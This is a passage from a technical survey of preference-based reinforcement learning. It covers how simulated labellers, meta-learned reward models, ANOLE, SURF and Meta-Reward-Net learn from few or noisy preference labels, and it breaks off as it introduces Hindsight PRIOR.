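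Which pairs a labeller gets wrong matters more than how many. The Mistake labeller is as likely to err when comparing a walking robot with one lying on its back as when comparing two nearly identical walks. The Stoc labeller's chance of error depends only on the gap in return between the clips. The Myopic labeller makes consistent errors, but they depend only on when the rewards arrive. None of the six is designed to make more errors on a particular posture or camera angle. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models this kind of flaw by letting the chance of an error depend on the pair itself.

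Even with more kinds of error, every label would still come from one known reward. Five of the six labellers satisfy the partial-return assumption by construction. The scripted teacher also reads quantities that a person cannot see on video. Because the same reward scores the agent, a labeller who wanted something better than the benchmark would count as wrong. The contractors who preferred an upright Ant in 2017 would have looked like noisy labellers.

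Kaufmann and colleagues, in their paper on real human feedback, nevertheless want synthetic labels to be a core part of every evaluation, because they allow many cheap and fair comparisons. They object to relying on synthetic labels alone. Human labelers get tired, lose concentration, misunderstand the task, disagree with each other and keep the training process waiting, and a program reproduces none of this. A program also can't supply the labels in a real application, where people are asked for preferences because nobody has a reward function.

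Metcalf and colleagues reach a similar conclusion after comparing oracle labels with crowd labels on three walker tasks. They consider synthetic labels good enough for developing methods and testing their components, although policies trained on crowd labels fell behind those trained on oracle labels late in training. They also point out that studies that add human labels usually test only the new method on them. Such a test can show that the method can work with human labels, but not whether it would still outperform competing methods.

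### Scripted labellers in 2026

Programs still supply the labels in much current work, often without wrong answers. For their offline experiments, Yang and colleagues used 2,000 preference pairs and a scripted teacher that declares a tie when two returns are close, much like B-Pref's Equal labeller. They removed the ties on one simple navigation task. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) generates labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, as the Stoc labeller does, and uses them only to build controlled datasets. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) simulate a labeller who names the type of behaviour in a clip, such as running, instead of comparing two clips. They say they simulated the labeller for ease of experiment and reproducibility, and they also test flaws modelled on B-Pref's.

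Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, come closer to a varied human population by simulating 30 users who want different things from a walking robot. Each user scores a clip on three qualities, such as energy efficiency, stability and regularity of gait, using personal weights that add up to one, and labels the clip good if the score exceeds 0.5. The program then applies one of B-Pref's five flaws, chosen at random, to each label. At the two noise levels tested, this changes 16% and 28% of the labels.

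This design mixes the flaws and drops the single shared reward, which answers two of the objections to B-Pref. But a simulated user can be short-sighted on one clip and not on the next, whereas a real person's habits would probably persist. The resulting policy is still scored with each user's formula, so the right answer is known in advance. Kim and colleagues leave real people to future work.

Some studies do check their results with human labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 78.6 with scripted labels and 75.5 with human ones, though on one walking dataset the score falls from 108 to 91. The comparison covers only the study's own method, a limitation Metcalf and colleagues had complained about.

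### Language models that play a user

SimTeacher can only compare segments, and it needs a reward function to do so. A language model can answer questions in words, so researchers can use one to simulate a conversation about preferences. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, did this for a household assistant that asks about its user's tastes, writes them down as rules and then chooses among several acceptable actions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 played the user. The researchers gave it a complete preference profile and instructed it to answer in a sentence or two, to say it had no strong preference on anything the profile left out, and never to invent a preference.

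The profile serves the same purpose as the benchmark reward for SimTeacher. For one set of kitchen tasks, the original human annotators had different preferences, so the researchers replaced their choices with 57 fixed rules, such as choosing a ceramic plate over a plastic one. An assistant scores a point when it picks the action that the rules select. Hyk and Saisubramanian state that this tests whether a method can recover a known profile, not whether the profile resembles a real person's preferences.

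They also wrote a hostile version of the user that contradicts its profile and changes its answers from one turn to the next, which is a much harsher test than reversing one label in ten. The assistant accepts a new rule only if accuracy on earlier decisions does not fall. Across three datasets, it accepted eight of the 33 changes proposed after misleading answers.

Thirty people then used the assistant on a similar set of kitchen tasks, and the ranking of methods changed. With the simulated user, a rival method called GATE, which works from the raw conversation instead of written rules, chose correctly in 100% of familiar situations, compared with 94.6% for the rule-writing assistant. With people, GATE fell to 69.5% and the assistant to 84.0%. The comparison is imperfect because GATE had 15 turns with the simulated user, while people answered at most five questions. Still, anyone choosing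 by the simulated scores for these situations would have picked the method that did worse with people.

A language model can also be a poor substitute for a person when its reactions serve as the training reward. *StudentSim* (2026) describes chess tutors trained on the responses of simulated students and judged by human experts. When OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.4 played the student, the tutor was less accurate than one with no reinforcement learning, mainly because it made more severe factual errors. A model trained to imitate students produced a better tutor on accuracy, guidance and personalization. The study simulated learners rather than preference labellers, but its result is a reason to test a simulated person against real people before training on its answers.

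## Reward models pre-trained on labels from earlier tasks

The PEBBLE experiments used up to 50,000 computed labels to teach a simulated robot arm a single task. At the 2017 contractors' pace, a person would need 42 to 69 hours to answer that many queries, and would have to start again for the next task. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) reduces the number of new labels needed by first training the reward model on labels from earlier tasks. Many tasks share steps. To open a window, drawer or door, for example, a robot must first reach the handle. A reward model trained on windows and drawers should therefore need fewer comparisons to learn about doors.

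### Finding weights that adapt quickly

Meta-learning trains a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from little data. Hejna and Sadigh use MAML, from *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), which looks for starting weights that can be adapted to a new task in a few training steps. They apply it only to the reward model because they expect adapting a policy directly would take more queries. The policy for each new task starts untrained.

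Let $\psi$ be the reward model's weights, $D_i$ the labels from earlier task $i$, and $L$ the cross-entropy loss. The inner step adapts the weights to one task's labels:

$$\psi_i = \psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi L(\psi, D_i)$$

The outer step then moves the starting weights so that the adapted weights fit their tasks better:

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta \nabla_\psi \sum_i L(\psi_i, D_i)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The outer step updates the starting weights $\psi$ using a loss that depends on the adapted weights $\psi_i$, so computing the update requires differentiating through the inner gradient step.

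A model with a single weight shows how MAML differs from fitting all the tasks at once. Suppose the loss on task 1 is $0.9\psi^2$, which is lowest at 0, and the loss on task 2 is $0.1(\psi-1)^2$, which is lowest at 1. Minimising the sum gives a weight of 0.1. With an inner step size of 0.5, one step from there takes the weight to 0.01 on task 1, but only to 0.19 on task 2. MAML's starting weight is 0.9, and one step takes it to 0.09 on task 1 and 0.91 on task 2, so the model fits both tasks well. MAML can start far from the minimum of task 1 because the loss there is steep enough for one step to cover most of the distance.

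### Learning the new task

Training on the new task follows the usual loop, and soft actor-critic improves the policy. In the Meta-World experiments, the labeller compares 8 to 20 pairs every 5,000 time steps. The first batch is chosen at random, and later batches are the pairs on which three reward models disagree most.

After each batch, the method resets the reward model to its pre-trained weights and adapts them to all the labels collected so far. Adaptation stops when the model's predictions match 95% of the labels. If that takes more than 40 steps, the method switches to ordinary training.

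The reset matters because MAML trains the weights to be a good starting point. As new labels arrive, the reward that best fits them changes, and weights already fitted to the first few labels may be a poor starting point for the larger set. Hejna and Sadigh tested a version that began with the pre-trained weights but kept updating them without resetting. It generally did better than PEBBLE but worse than the full method.

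### Where the two sets of labels come from

Hejna and Sadigh describe several ways to get labels for earlier tasks. If the rewards are known, an oracle can label the segments. If only trained policies are available, a program can mark clips from a task's own policy as preferred to clips from other tasks' policies. For a drawer-opening task, a clip from the drawer-opening policy would beat one from a window-closing policy. This method needs no reward function, but its labels would probably be of little use for judging which of two attempts at opening the drawer was better. People could also supply the labels.

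All the experiments used the first method. The labels for the new task are supposed to come from a user, but a scripted teacher supplied them in most of the tests:

| New task | Computed labels from earlier tasks | Labels for the new task | Labeller for the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Meta-World arm tasks | 1,500,000 | 200 to 2,500 each | Scripted teacher |
| Window Close and Door Close, from Meta-World | 1,500,000 | 64 and 100 | One expert |
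| Point Mass (move a point to a hidden goal) | 64,000 | 36 | One expert |
| Reacher (move an arm to a hidden goal) | 48,000 | 48 | Four people |
| Reaching with a Franka Panda arm | 450,000 | 200 | Scripted teacher |
| Pushing a block with a Franka Panda arm | About 300,000 | 2,000 | Scripted teacher |

The Meta-World total comes from ten tasks, with 25 object arrangements per task and 6,000 labels per arrangement. Most of the clips show scripted expert policies with some noise added to their actions. Pre-training therefore relied on existing solutions to these tasks as well as on their rewards.

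### Results in simulation, with people and on a robot

Hejna and Sadigh tested their method on six Meta-World tasks that were not among the ten used for pre-training, with a twentieth of PEBBLE's original label budget for each. Their method succeeded nearly 100% of the time on almost all six, and it matched soft actor-critic trained on the benchmark reward on every task except Button Press. PEBBLE failed to learn a useful policy from so few labels, but with its full budget it did about as well as their method. On three tasks, their method did nearly as well when its label budget was halved.

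The twentyfold reduction counts only labels for the new task. It saves about 93,000 labels across the six tasks, or 15,500 per task. If every label took the same effort, the savings would match the 1.5 million pre-training labels after about 97 new tasks. Computed labels take almost no effort, so the method makes most sense for someone who has many simulated tasks with known rewards and wants to train one more with human labels.

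For the first tests with human labels, an expert who knew the benchmarks trained two policies per method on each of four tasks. Disagreement sampling often picked pairs that looked identical to a person, so Hejna and Sadigh let people skip queries, chose half of the Meta-World queries at random, and trained the policy for longer between batches. The expert trained all four policies for a task at once. Labelling took about 45 minutes for Window Close, which PEBBLE never learned, and about an hour for Door Close.

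Pre-training also made the Meta-World queries easier to answer, probably because the agent started handling objects sooner. Near the end of the window task, one query from the pre-trained method showed a closed window and an open one. PEBBLE's query at the same point showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart. On these tasks, the expert skipped fewer queries and agreed with the benchmark reward more often when training the pre-trained method.

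Four people, including the expert, then labelled Reacher, and all of them got better results with the pre-trained method than with PEBBLE. Performance declined when a person's answers agreed with the benchmark reward less than 75% of the time. That threshold is only a rough guide, because it is based on one policy per person and method. But a threshold near 75% would be a problem on harder tasks, such as the backflips that students labelled for RIME, where agreement was well below that. The rule that the reward model must match 95% of the labels is one likely weakness, because the model then also learns many of the labeller's mistakes.

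The Franka Panda experiments tested whether the policies worked on a physical robot. All the training took place in simulation, with computed labels, so they say nothing about human feedback. The table gives the average distance from the goal at the end:

| Task and goal | Pre-trained method | PEBBLE | Distance that counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, first goal | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm | 2.5 cm |
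| Reaching, second goal | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Pushing, first goal | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm | 5 cm |
| Pushing, second goal | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm | 5 cm |

The pre-trained method came closer every time, but its average distance never met the study's standard for success. Hejna and Sadigh cite the large gap between simulation and the physical robot as a reason.

### What the new task must have in common with the earlier ones

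The reward model takes states and actions as input, so they must have the same format in every task. The physics may differ, as it does between a drawer and a window, but data from a robot with a different set of joints would not fit the network's input. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction by adding a small input network for each task, which converts its states and actions into a common format. When the earlier labels came from a different simulated robot, the agents' success rates fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. *Robometer* (2026) avoids the problem by training a reward model on video, which has much the same format whatever the robot's joint measurements are.

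The tasks must also be related. Hejna and Sadigh expect that training a reward model from scratch would work better than adapting an old one if the new task were very different, but they did not test how different it would have to be. In most of their experiments outside Meta-World, the new task differed from the earlier ones only in the position of the goal or the target speed. They suspect that pre-training hurt the reward model on Door Close. An arm can close the door by slamming into it, but the pre-trained reward favoured grasping the handle first.

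*PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how much the choice of earlier task matters, though it uses a different method. It copies labels from an earlier task to a new one, which needs no labels of its own. To do this, it pairs clips from the two tasks using optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two collections of items. Clips match well if their distances from the other clips in their own task are similar. When the earlier task was pressing a button, 87% of the copied labels agreed with the benchmark reward for opening a window, but only 69.5% did for sweeping an object into place. The average over ten pairs of tasks was 74.9%. With a reward model designed to tolerate errors, agents trained on copied labels succeeded 78.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% for a standard method trained on scripted labels.

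High accuracy on the earlier tasks does not guarantee good transfer. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) compares ways of training a reward model on three Meta-World tasks: pushing an object, pushing it past a wall, and lifting it over a wall to a new place. It then tests transfer to a fourth task, picking up an object and placing it somewhere with no wall in the way. A model that also learned from written reasons for each preference was about as accurate as the others on the three training tasks but transferred better to the fourth.

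Pre-training also needs many labels, and in these experiments all of them were correct. Hejna and Sadigh used 1.5 million on Meta-World, a number Liu and colleagues consider impractical in many settings. Wang and colleagues retested the method with 100 human labels on each of two or three earlier tasks and another 100 on the new one, and it performed poorly throughout. They attribute this to too little pre-training data, which is plausible, since even 300 labels are 5,000 times fewer than Hejna and Sadigh used. But the labels in the retest also came from people instead of a program, so we can't tell how much of the poor performance was due to labelling errors. Nobody in these studies repeated the full-scale pre-training with some of the labels flipped.

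Finally, the user's preferences must roughly match those behind the earlier labels. If the benchmark rewards fast movement and the user wants gentle movement, the user's labels have to override what the model learned in pre-training. Adaptation fits the model to the pairs the user has compared, but the old preferences probably persist in situations the user has not seen. Hejna and Sadigh measured success with the benchmark reward, so their experiments could not reveal this problem. Methods that use no labels on the new task, such as PEARL and PrefO2O, depend on this match even more, because the user cannot correct them.

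Pre-training on labels from different people, as well as different tasks, is one way to relax the assumption. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) does this for language models by applying MAML with each user as a separate task. The starting weights are learned from many people's preferences, and a few comparisons adapt them to a new person.

### Choosing questions when some answers are wrong

*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces ANOLE, a method that adapts the policy instead of the reward model and is designed to allow for wrong answers. ANOLE first trains one policy on many versions of a task, such as running in different directions. The policy takes in a short list of numbers, called a task embedding, that specifies which version to perform. To adapt to a new user, ANOLE only has to find the right embedding, without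 retraining any network.

The method starts with a pool of candidate embeddings. A separate network, trained on the earlier tasks, predicts which of two clips a user would prefer under each candidate. If the user's answers were always correct, the best strategy would be to choose a pair of clips that splits the candidates' predictions in half, then discard the candidates that the answer contradicts. But a single wrong answer would permanently eliminate the right candidate.

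ANOLE therefore keeps contradicted candidates and gives them less weight. Its rule comes from a problem in information theory, the Rényi-Ulam game, in which one player must guess what another is thinking of although some of the answers may be false. Suppose the method allows for up to $E$ wrong answers, $n$ questions remain, and a candidate has contradicted $e$ answers so far. Its weight is

$$w = \sum_{\ell=0}^{E-e} \binom{n}{\ell}$$

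A candidate's weight is the number of ways the remaining answers could be right or wrong with no more than $E$ errors in total. A candidate that contradicts more than $E$ answers has weight zero. The sum of the weights is called Berlekamp's volume.

In the experiments, ANOLE asked ten questions and allowed for two errors, which gives a pool of 18 candidates. Each starts with a weight of 1 + 10 + 45 = 56, so the total is 1,008. After the first answer, a candidate that predicted it has a weight of 46, and one that did not has 10. If nine candidates predicted each answer, the total falls to 504 either way. Before each question, ANOLE examines 100 random pairs of clips and picks the pair for which the larger of the two possible totals is smallest. After ten questions, it chooses the candidate with the fewest contradictions.

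Ren and colleagues tested ANOLE on six simulated walking and running benchmarks, using a scripted teacher that reversed each answer with 20% probability. ANOLE clearly outperformed both random questions and the strategy that discards candidates after one contradiction. When the teacher made no errors, the discarding strategy did as well as ANOLE. The wrong answers still hurt ANOLE somewhat. Its weights allow for up to two errors in ten answers, and at this error rate there is about a one-in-three chance of more.

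ANOLE's advantage also depends on the kind of error. When the teacher's mistakes followed the Bradley-Terry formula, and so occurred mainly on close pairs, ANOLE did no better than the simpler strategies. Most of its questions compared clearly different clips, so the teacher rarely made a mistake.

In a small test of ANOLE, a person answered 600 questions across three tasks and got 6.2% wrong. If such errors are independent, a set of ten answers would contain more than two errors only about 2% of the time. The questions were easy to judge because the person saw each agent's path on a flat map, along with an arrow showing the assigned direction. The results show that ANOLE works with occasional human errors, but the test did not include a user with a goal of their own.

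Ten questions is far fewer than Hejna and Sadigh needed, but ANOLE solves an easier problem. It assumes that only the reward changes between tasks, while the robot and its surroundings stay the same. It also draws its candidates from the range of embeddings seen in training, so it can only select a behaviour close to one it has already learned. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same tasks.

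### Reading the labels as context

Transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, can adapt to a new task without weight updates. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* trains one across many tasks using only preferences. For a new task, the model receives a few labelled examples in its input, much as a chatbot can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt. It must then infer the goal from these examples and act on it.

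The study tested two kinds of label. One compares two actions in the same state. The other compares two whole attempts, and a second transformer uses the labelled pair to estimate a reward for every step. The policy then takes these estimated rewards as input.

One test used a grid of 100 squares with a hidden goal, with 80 goal positions for training and 20 for testing. The other used a robot arm reaching for a point, with 45 goals for training and five for testing. The models saw at most three labelled attempts at each new task. On the arm task, the model trained on comparisons of single actions outperformed a transformer trained with rewards and examples of the best actions. The model trained on comparisons of whole attempts did worse, but it outperformed soft actor-critic trained from scratch on the true reward for 1,000 episodes.

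Like the other methods, this one relies on many old labels to keep the number of new ones small. Training on whole attempts used 5,000 labelled pairs per task, or 400,000 for the grid. The program computed the comparisons of single actions from how well each action would turn out if the agent played perfectly afterwards. A person often could not judge this, so these comparisons would be especially hard to get from people.

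The researchers suggest that language models could supply labels cheaply, and tested this on the grid. Several small open models did badly because they miscounted how often the agent was on the goal square. GPT-4.1 labelled all 100 test pairs correctly, but the prompt included the goal's position and the scoring rule, so the model only had to apply a known reward.

The study explicitly assumes that test tasks come from the same family as the training tasks, and all of its test tasks did. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) applies a similar idea to differences between people. Its transformer reads several of one person's choices between chatbot responses and predicts that person's next choice.

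## Getting more from a few labels: SURF and Meta-Reward-Net

Pre-training only helps someone who has related tasks and labels for them. Two methods from 2022 are instead designed to get more from the labels for the current task. SURF makes extra training pairs by trimming labelled clips and by using the reward model to label new pairs. Meta-Reward-Net uses each label both to train the reward model and to test the Q-function that the learned reward produces. Both methods build on PEBBLE, and the experiments for both include tasks with only 100 labels, which would take a person five to eight minutes to give at the 2017 contractors' pace.

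### How SURF labels its own pairs

During training, an agent stores far more behaviour than anyone could label. Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, and it had already worked well in computer vision. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) applied it to reward models using pseudo-labels, which are labels that a model generates for its own training.

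For each unlabelled pair, SURF computes the Bradley-Terry probability and marks the segment with the higher predicted return as preferred. It trains on this answer only if the probability exceeds a threshold, $\tau$:

$$L_{\text{SURF}} = L(\text{labelled pair}) + \lambda \, L(\text{pseudo-labelled pair}) \quad \text{if } \max\{P(A \succ B),\, P(B \succ A)\} > \tau$$

The second term is zero below the threshold. The weight $\lambda$ is 1, and each training batch contains four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one. In total, SURF draws 100 unlabelled pairs per label when the feedback budget is under 1,000 and 10 per label otherwise.

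The threshold is 0.99 on most tasks and 0.999 on the others, which correspond to gaps in predicted return of 4.6 and 6.9. Predicted rewards lie between −1 and 1 and segments are 60 steps long, so an average difference of only 0.08 per step passes the lower threshold.

A single pseudo-label has little effect. When the model gives the label a probability of 0.99, its gradient is only 0.01, and it always widens a gap the model already predicts. Park and colleagues expect the benefit to come from many such pairs, which push the model towards confident predictions across all stored behaviour. Performance fell when they lowered the threshold to 0.95. It also fell slightly when they used seven unlabelled pairs per labelled one, probably because the model overfitted to the unlabelled data.

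### Cropping segments

SURF also makes new pairs by cropping. It cuts both segments of a pair to the same random length, between 45 and 55 steps, and picks a separate starting point for each. The cropped pair keeps the original label. The lengths must match because the model compares sums of rewards. One labelled pair can produce 1,441 different crops, although they overlap heavily.

Cropping assumes that the labeller would give the same answer if the clips were slightly shorter or began a moment later. That assumption is reasonable for steady walking, but not if the answer depended on a fall at the end. About a third of crops remove at least the last seven steps of a given segment, which B-Pref's Myopic labeller weights most heavily.

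### SURF's results with correct labels

Park and colleagues tested SURF on six Meta-World arm tasks and three walking or running tasks, with five runs each. An oracle supplied all the labels. Given the same number of labels, SURF did better than PEBBLE on every task. On four of the arm tasks, it matched soft actor-critic trained on the benchmark reward. It needed 400 labels to do so on Window Open, whereas PEBBLE had needed 2,500 in the PEBBLE study.

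On Walker, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped alone, and using both worked best. Adding random noise to the states, another way to create extra training data, made PEBBLE worse. SURF's advantage was largest with 50 or 100 labels. It also improved on PEBBLE when the agent received images instead of measurements of its state.

### The reward model as a second labeller

Pseudo-labels make the reward model a second source of labels, but all its information about the task comes from the labeller. If a labeller wrongly prefers a walker that drags one leg, the model may learn to reward dragging. It can then produce high-confidence pseudo-labels that favour dragging in clips nobody has labelled, and be trained on those too. The threshold does not prevent this because it filters pseudo-labels by the size of the gap the model predicts, not by whether the prediction is right.

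Confidence can also grow without any new evidence. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, point out that the usual loss always falls when the model widens the gap on a pair whose label it already predicts. With few labels, the model becomes overconfident about the pairs it has seen and generalises poorly. Their remedy is the label softening that B-Pref tested. Lowering a label of 1 to $1-\varepsilon$ makes the best gap finite:

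$$\hat R(A) - \hat R(B) = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the best gap is 4.6, which is also the threshold above which SURF uses its own predictions as labels on most tasks. Even this little softening improved performance noticeably, and tasks with fewer labels did best with more softening. Overconfidence is a problem even when the labels are correct, as they were in these experiments.

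SURF's one safeguard is that it recomputes the pseudo-labels for every batch, so a correct new label can change them. If the model wrongly predicts a gap of 4.6, a correct label contributes a gradient of 0.99 toward fixing the error, while four pseudo-labels at that gap contribute a total of only 0.04 toward reinforcing it. But SURF may not get the correct label. It chooses pairs to label by disagreement sampling, which is unlikely to select a pair if all the copies of the reward model are confident in the same wrong answer.

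Later methods are more careful about which pseudo-labels to use. *LEASE* (2024), an offline method, accepts a pseudo-label only if the reward model's confidence is high and a separate measure of its uncertainty is low. *PerSPL* (2026), which learns each user's preferences separately, uses only real labels for its first round of training and for calibrating the model's confidence. It restarts the reward model from random weights in each round, but the new model still trains on pseudo-labels from the old one. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* matches unlabelled clips to labelled ones and combines the labels of the closest matches. This doesn't rely on the reward model's confidence, but a wrong label can still spread to similar clips.

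Robot imitation learning has the same problem, which *Old Experience, New Lessons* (2026) describes as confirmation bias. Its method keeps a robot's new labels for old experience only if later versions of the policy agree with them, though the paper notes that labels can pass this check and still be wrong.

### How Meta-Reward-Net tests the Q-function

In PEBBLE, the reward model trains the Q-function, and the Q-function trains the policy. Nothing tells the reward model whether the resulting Q-function is any good. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Reward-Net*, use the preference labels to check. Let $\psi$ be the reward model's weights and $\theta$ the Q-function's. Each check has four steps:

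1. The method takes a batch of stored steps, assigns rewards with the current reward model, and makes a trial update to a copy of the Q-function:
$$\hat\theta = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta J_Q(\theta, \psi)$$
Here $J_Q$ is the usual training loss for the Q-function. It is the squared difference between a step's Q-value and the predicted reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

2. The updated copy predicts the answer to each labelled query from the Q-values of the two segments' first states and actions:
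$$P_{\hat\theta}(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(Q_{\hat\theta}(s_0^A,\, a_0^A) - Q_{\hat\theta}(s_0^B,\, a_0^B))}}$$
The cross-entropy between these predictions and the labels is the outer loss, $L_{\text{meta}}$.

3. The method works back through the trial update to find how the predicted rewards affected the outer loss. It then changes the reward model to reduce that loss:
$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta \nabla_\psi L_{\text{meta}}(\hat\theta(\psi))$$

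4. It discards the copy, updates the real Q-function with the revised rewards, and then improves the policy.

In effect, step 3 raises the reward for a stored step if a higher Q-value there would have improved the predictions, and lowers it if a higher Q-value would have worsened them. Like MAML, the method differentiates through a gradient step, but it works on a single task.

Suppose the labeller preferred segment A, but the Q-function ranks B higher. For simplicity, assume that each update moves a Q-value halfway to its target, that the outer step size is 0.5, and that the two rewards can change independently.

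| Quantity for the first step | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Q-value at the start | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Predicted reward | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Discounted value of the next state | 2.00 | 2.60 |
| Q-value after the trial update | 2.10 | 3.10 |
| Revised reward | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Q-value after the real update | 2.19 | 3.01 |

After the trial update, the predicted probability of the labeller's answer is 0.27. With the revised rewards, it rises to 0.31.

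The full objective has two levels, with the reward model on the outside and the Q-function on the inside:

$$\min_\psi \; L_{\text{meta}}(\theta^*(\psi)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(\psi) = \arg\min_\theta J_Q(\theta, \psi)$$

Solving the inner problem fully for every change to the reward would take too long, so Meta-Reward-Net approximates the solution with a single trial update. It does this only once every 1,000 to 10,000 steps, depending on the task. Liu and colleagues prove that, under smoothness and boundedness conditions, the gradient of the outer loss approaches zero. This means that the procedure stabilizes, but the proof doesn't show that the learned reward is correct.

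### Predicting a label from the first step

The labeller judges a whole clip, but the outer loss uses only the clip's first state and action. Liu and colleagues justify this by treating the Q-value as the clip's expected return, but an expectation cannot reflect what happened in a particular clip.

Two clips can show a robot arm starting from the same position and making the same first movement, then grasping a handle in one clip and missing it in the other. The Q-function receives identical inputs and returns identical values, so the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69 whichever clip the labeller preferred. Raising one value raises the other by the same amount, so the gradients cancel and the label contributes nothing to the outer loss's gradient.

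If the first steps are almost identical, the prediction is still close to 0.5. The outer loss then pushes the Q-function to exaggerate a small difference that may have had nothing to do with the labeller's choice.

Exact matches are probably rare, and the start of a clip often helps predict the rest. A walker that begins upright, for example, will usually do better than one that begins on the floor. In such cases the outer loss gets a useful signal, but any label that depended on later events looks like an error.

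The Q-value also includes rewards from after the clip ends, which the labeller never sees. With PEBBLE's discount of 0.99 and a steady reward, these make up about 60% of the Q-value at the start of a 50-step clip. The Q-function also predicts rewards under the current policy, while an older policy may have produced the clip.

A two-level method does not have to make this assumption. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) also adjusts the reward in an outer loop, but its outer loss compares the summed rewards of whole segments, as the usual Bradley-Terry fit does.

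### Why the usual loss must stay

Meta-Reward-Net still trains the reward model with the usual cross-entropy loss on whole segments. Liu and colleagues argue that this loss keeps the reward consistent with the labels, while the outer loss improves the Q-function, and that the method needs both.

Only the usual loss uses what happened after the first step. In the robot arm example, it can train the reward model to reward grasping the handle. The outer loss also does not determine when a reward should arrive, because one large reward now and several smaller ones later can produce the same Q-value.

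The outer loss can damage a correct reward. Early in training, the Q-function may predict labels badly because it has not yet adjusted to the reward model. In the worked example, the outer step would change the two rewards by the same amounts even if they had already been correct. The usual loss can move them back toward their correct values.

### Results with few labels

Liu and colleagues used the same nine tasks as Park and colleagues and ran each method ten times. An oracle again supplied the labels, although the paper sometimes calls them human feedback.

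| Task | Labels |
|---|---|
| Walker, Cheetah, Button Press, Window Open | 100 each |
| Quadruped | 700 |
| Door Open, Drawer Open | 1,000 each |
| Sweep Into | 4,000 |
| Hammer | 10,000 |

Liu and colleagues compared Meta-Reward-Net with PrefPPO, PEBBLE and SURF, using soft actor-critic trained on the benchmark reward as an upper limit. Meta-Reward-Net clearly beat the other preference-based methods on the arm tasks but did not reach the upper limit. It also led on the walking and running tasks, where SURF did about as well as PEBBLE. When they increased the number of labels from 100 to 2,000 on Walker and Door Open, the methods' results converged.

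The evidence that the Q-function itself improved is weaker. Its mean squared error on Walker was 0.10 with Meta-Reward-Net and 0.12 with PEBBLE. On Door Open, the errors were 0.48 and 0.52. Both differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

Bai and colleagues later retested these methods on six of the nine tasks with correct labels and budgets of 100 to 4,000. Each score is a fraction of what soft actor-critic achieved with the benchmark reward:

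| Method | Walking and running | Arm tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| PEBBLE | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Meta-Reward-Net | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| STAR | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

SURF's score contradicts its original results. Different label budgets may be part of the reason, since Window Open had 100 labels here and 400 in the original study. But SURF's advantage on Walker was largest with very few labels, so a small budget alone is not a convincing explanation. Bai and colleagues also gave all the methods the same settings, which may not have suited SURF.

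The comparison is not neutral either, because STAR is the team's own method and two of its designers also worked on Meta-Reward-Net. *RIME*, by an unrelated team, gives Meta-Reward-Net some support. It reports that with correct labels and larger budgets, Meta-Reward-Net averaged a 67% success rate on Hammer, compared with 37% for PEBBLE, though results varied widely between runs. The two methods were much closer on the other three tasks tested.

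### When one wrong label counts many times

With 100 labels, each one is 1% of what the reward model learns about the task, so there are few correct labels to outweigh a wrong one. SURF reuses each label on different crops of the same clips and may spread it to other clips through pseudo-labels. Meta-Reward-Net uses each label in two losses. The outer loss also changes the rewards of stored steps outside the labelled clips, and those rewards train the Q-function.

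This suggests that wrong labels should hurt both methods more than they hurt PEBBLE. The opposite is also possible, because cropping makes individual clips harder to memorise, which could stop the reward model from fitting isolated mistakes. The original experiments used only correct labels, so they cannot settle the question. In the RIME experiments, where some labels were reversed, both methods had lower average scores than PEBBLE on all six tasks.

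## Hindsight PRIOR: inferring which moments decided a label

SURF and Meta-Reward-Net use each label more than once, but neither identifies which part of the clip decided the label. A labeller may prefer one 50-step clip of a robot arm to another because of a few steps in which the gripper closed on a handle, but the label does not record which steps mattered. The credit assignment problem is the task of working out how much each moment contributed to an outcome. Hindsight PRIOR, which Verma and Metcalf (2024) introduced in *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, estimates each moment's contribution with a second network that learns to predict what will happen next.

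### Why one label leaves the rewards open

The Bradley-Terry fit uses only the sum of the predicted rewards in a segment. Suppose the labeller prefers a three-step segment whose predicted return is 6. Rewards of (2, 2, 2), (0, 6, 0) and (5, −4, 5) all add up to 6, so they give the same predicted preference and the same loss. But the policy trains on the individual rewards, so it would learn very different behaviour from each set.

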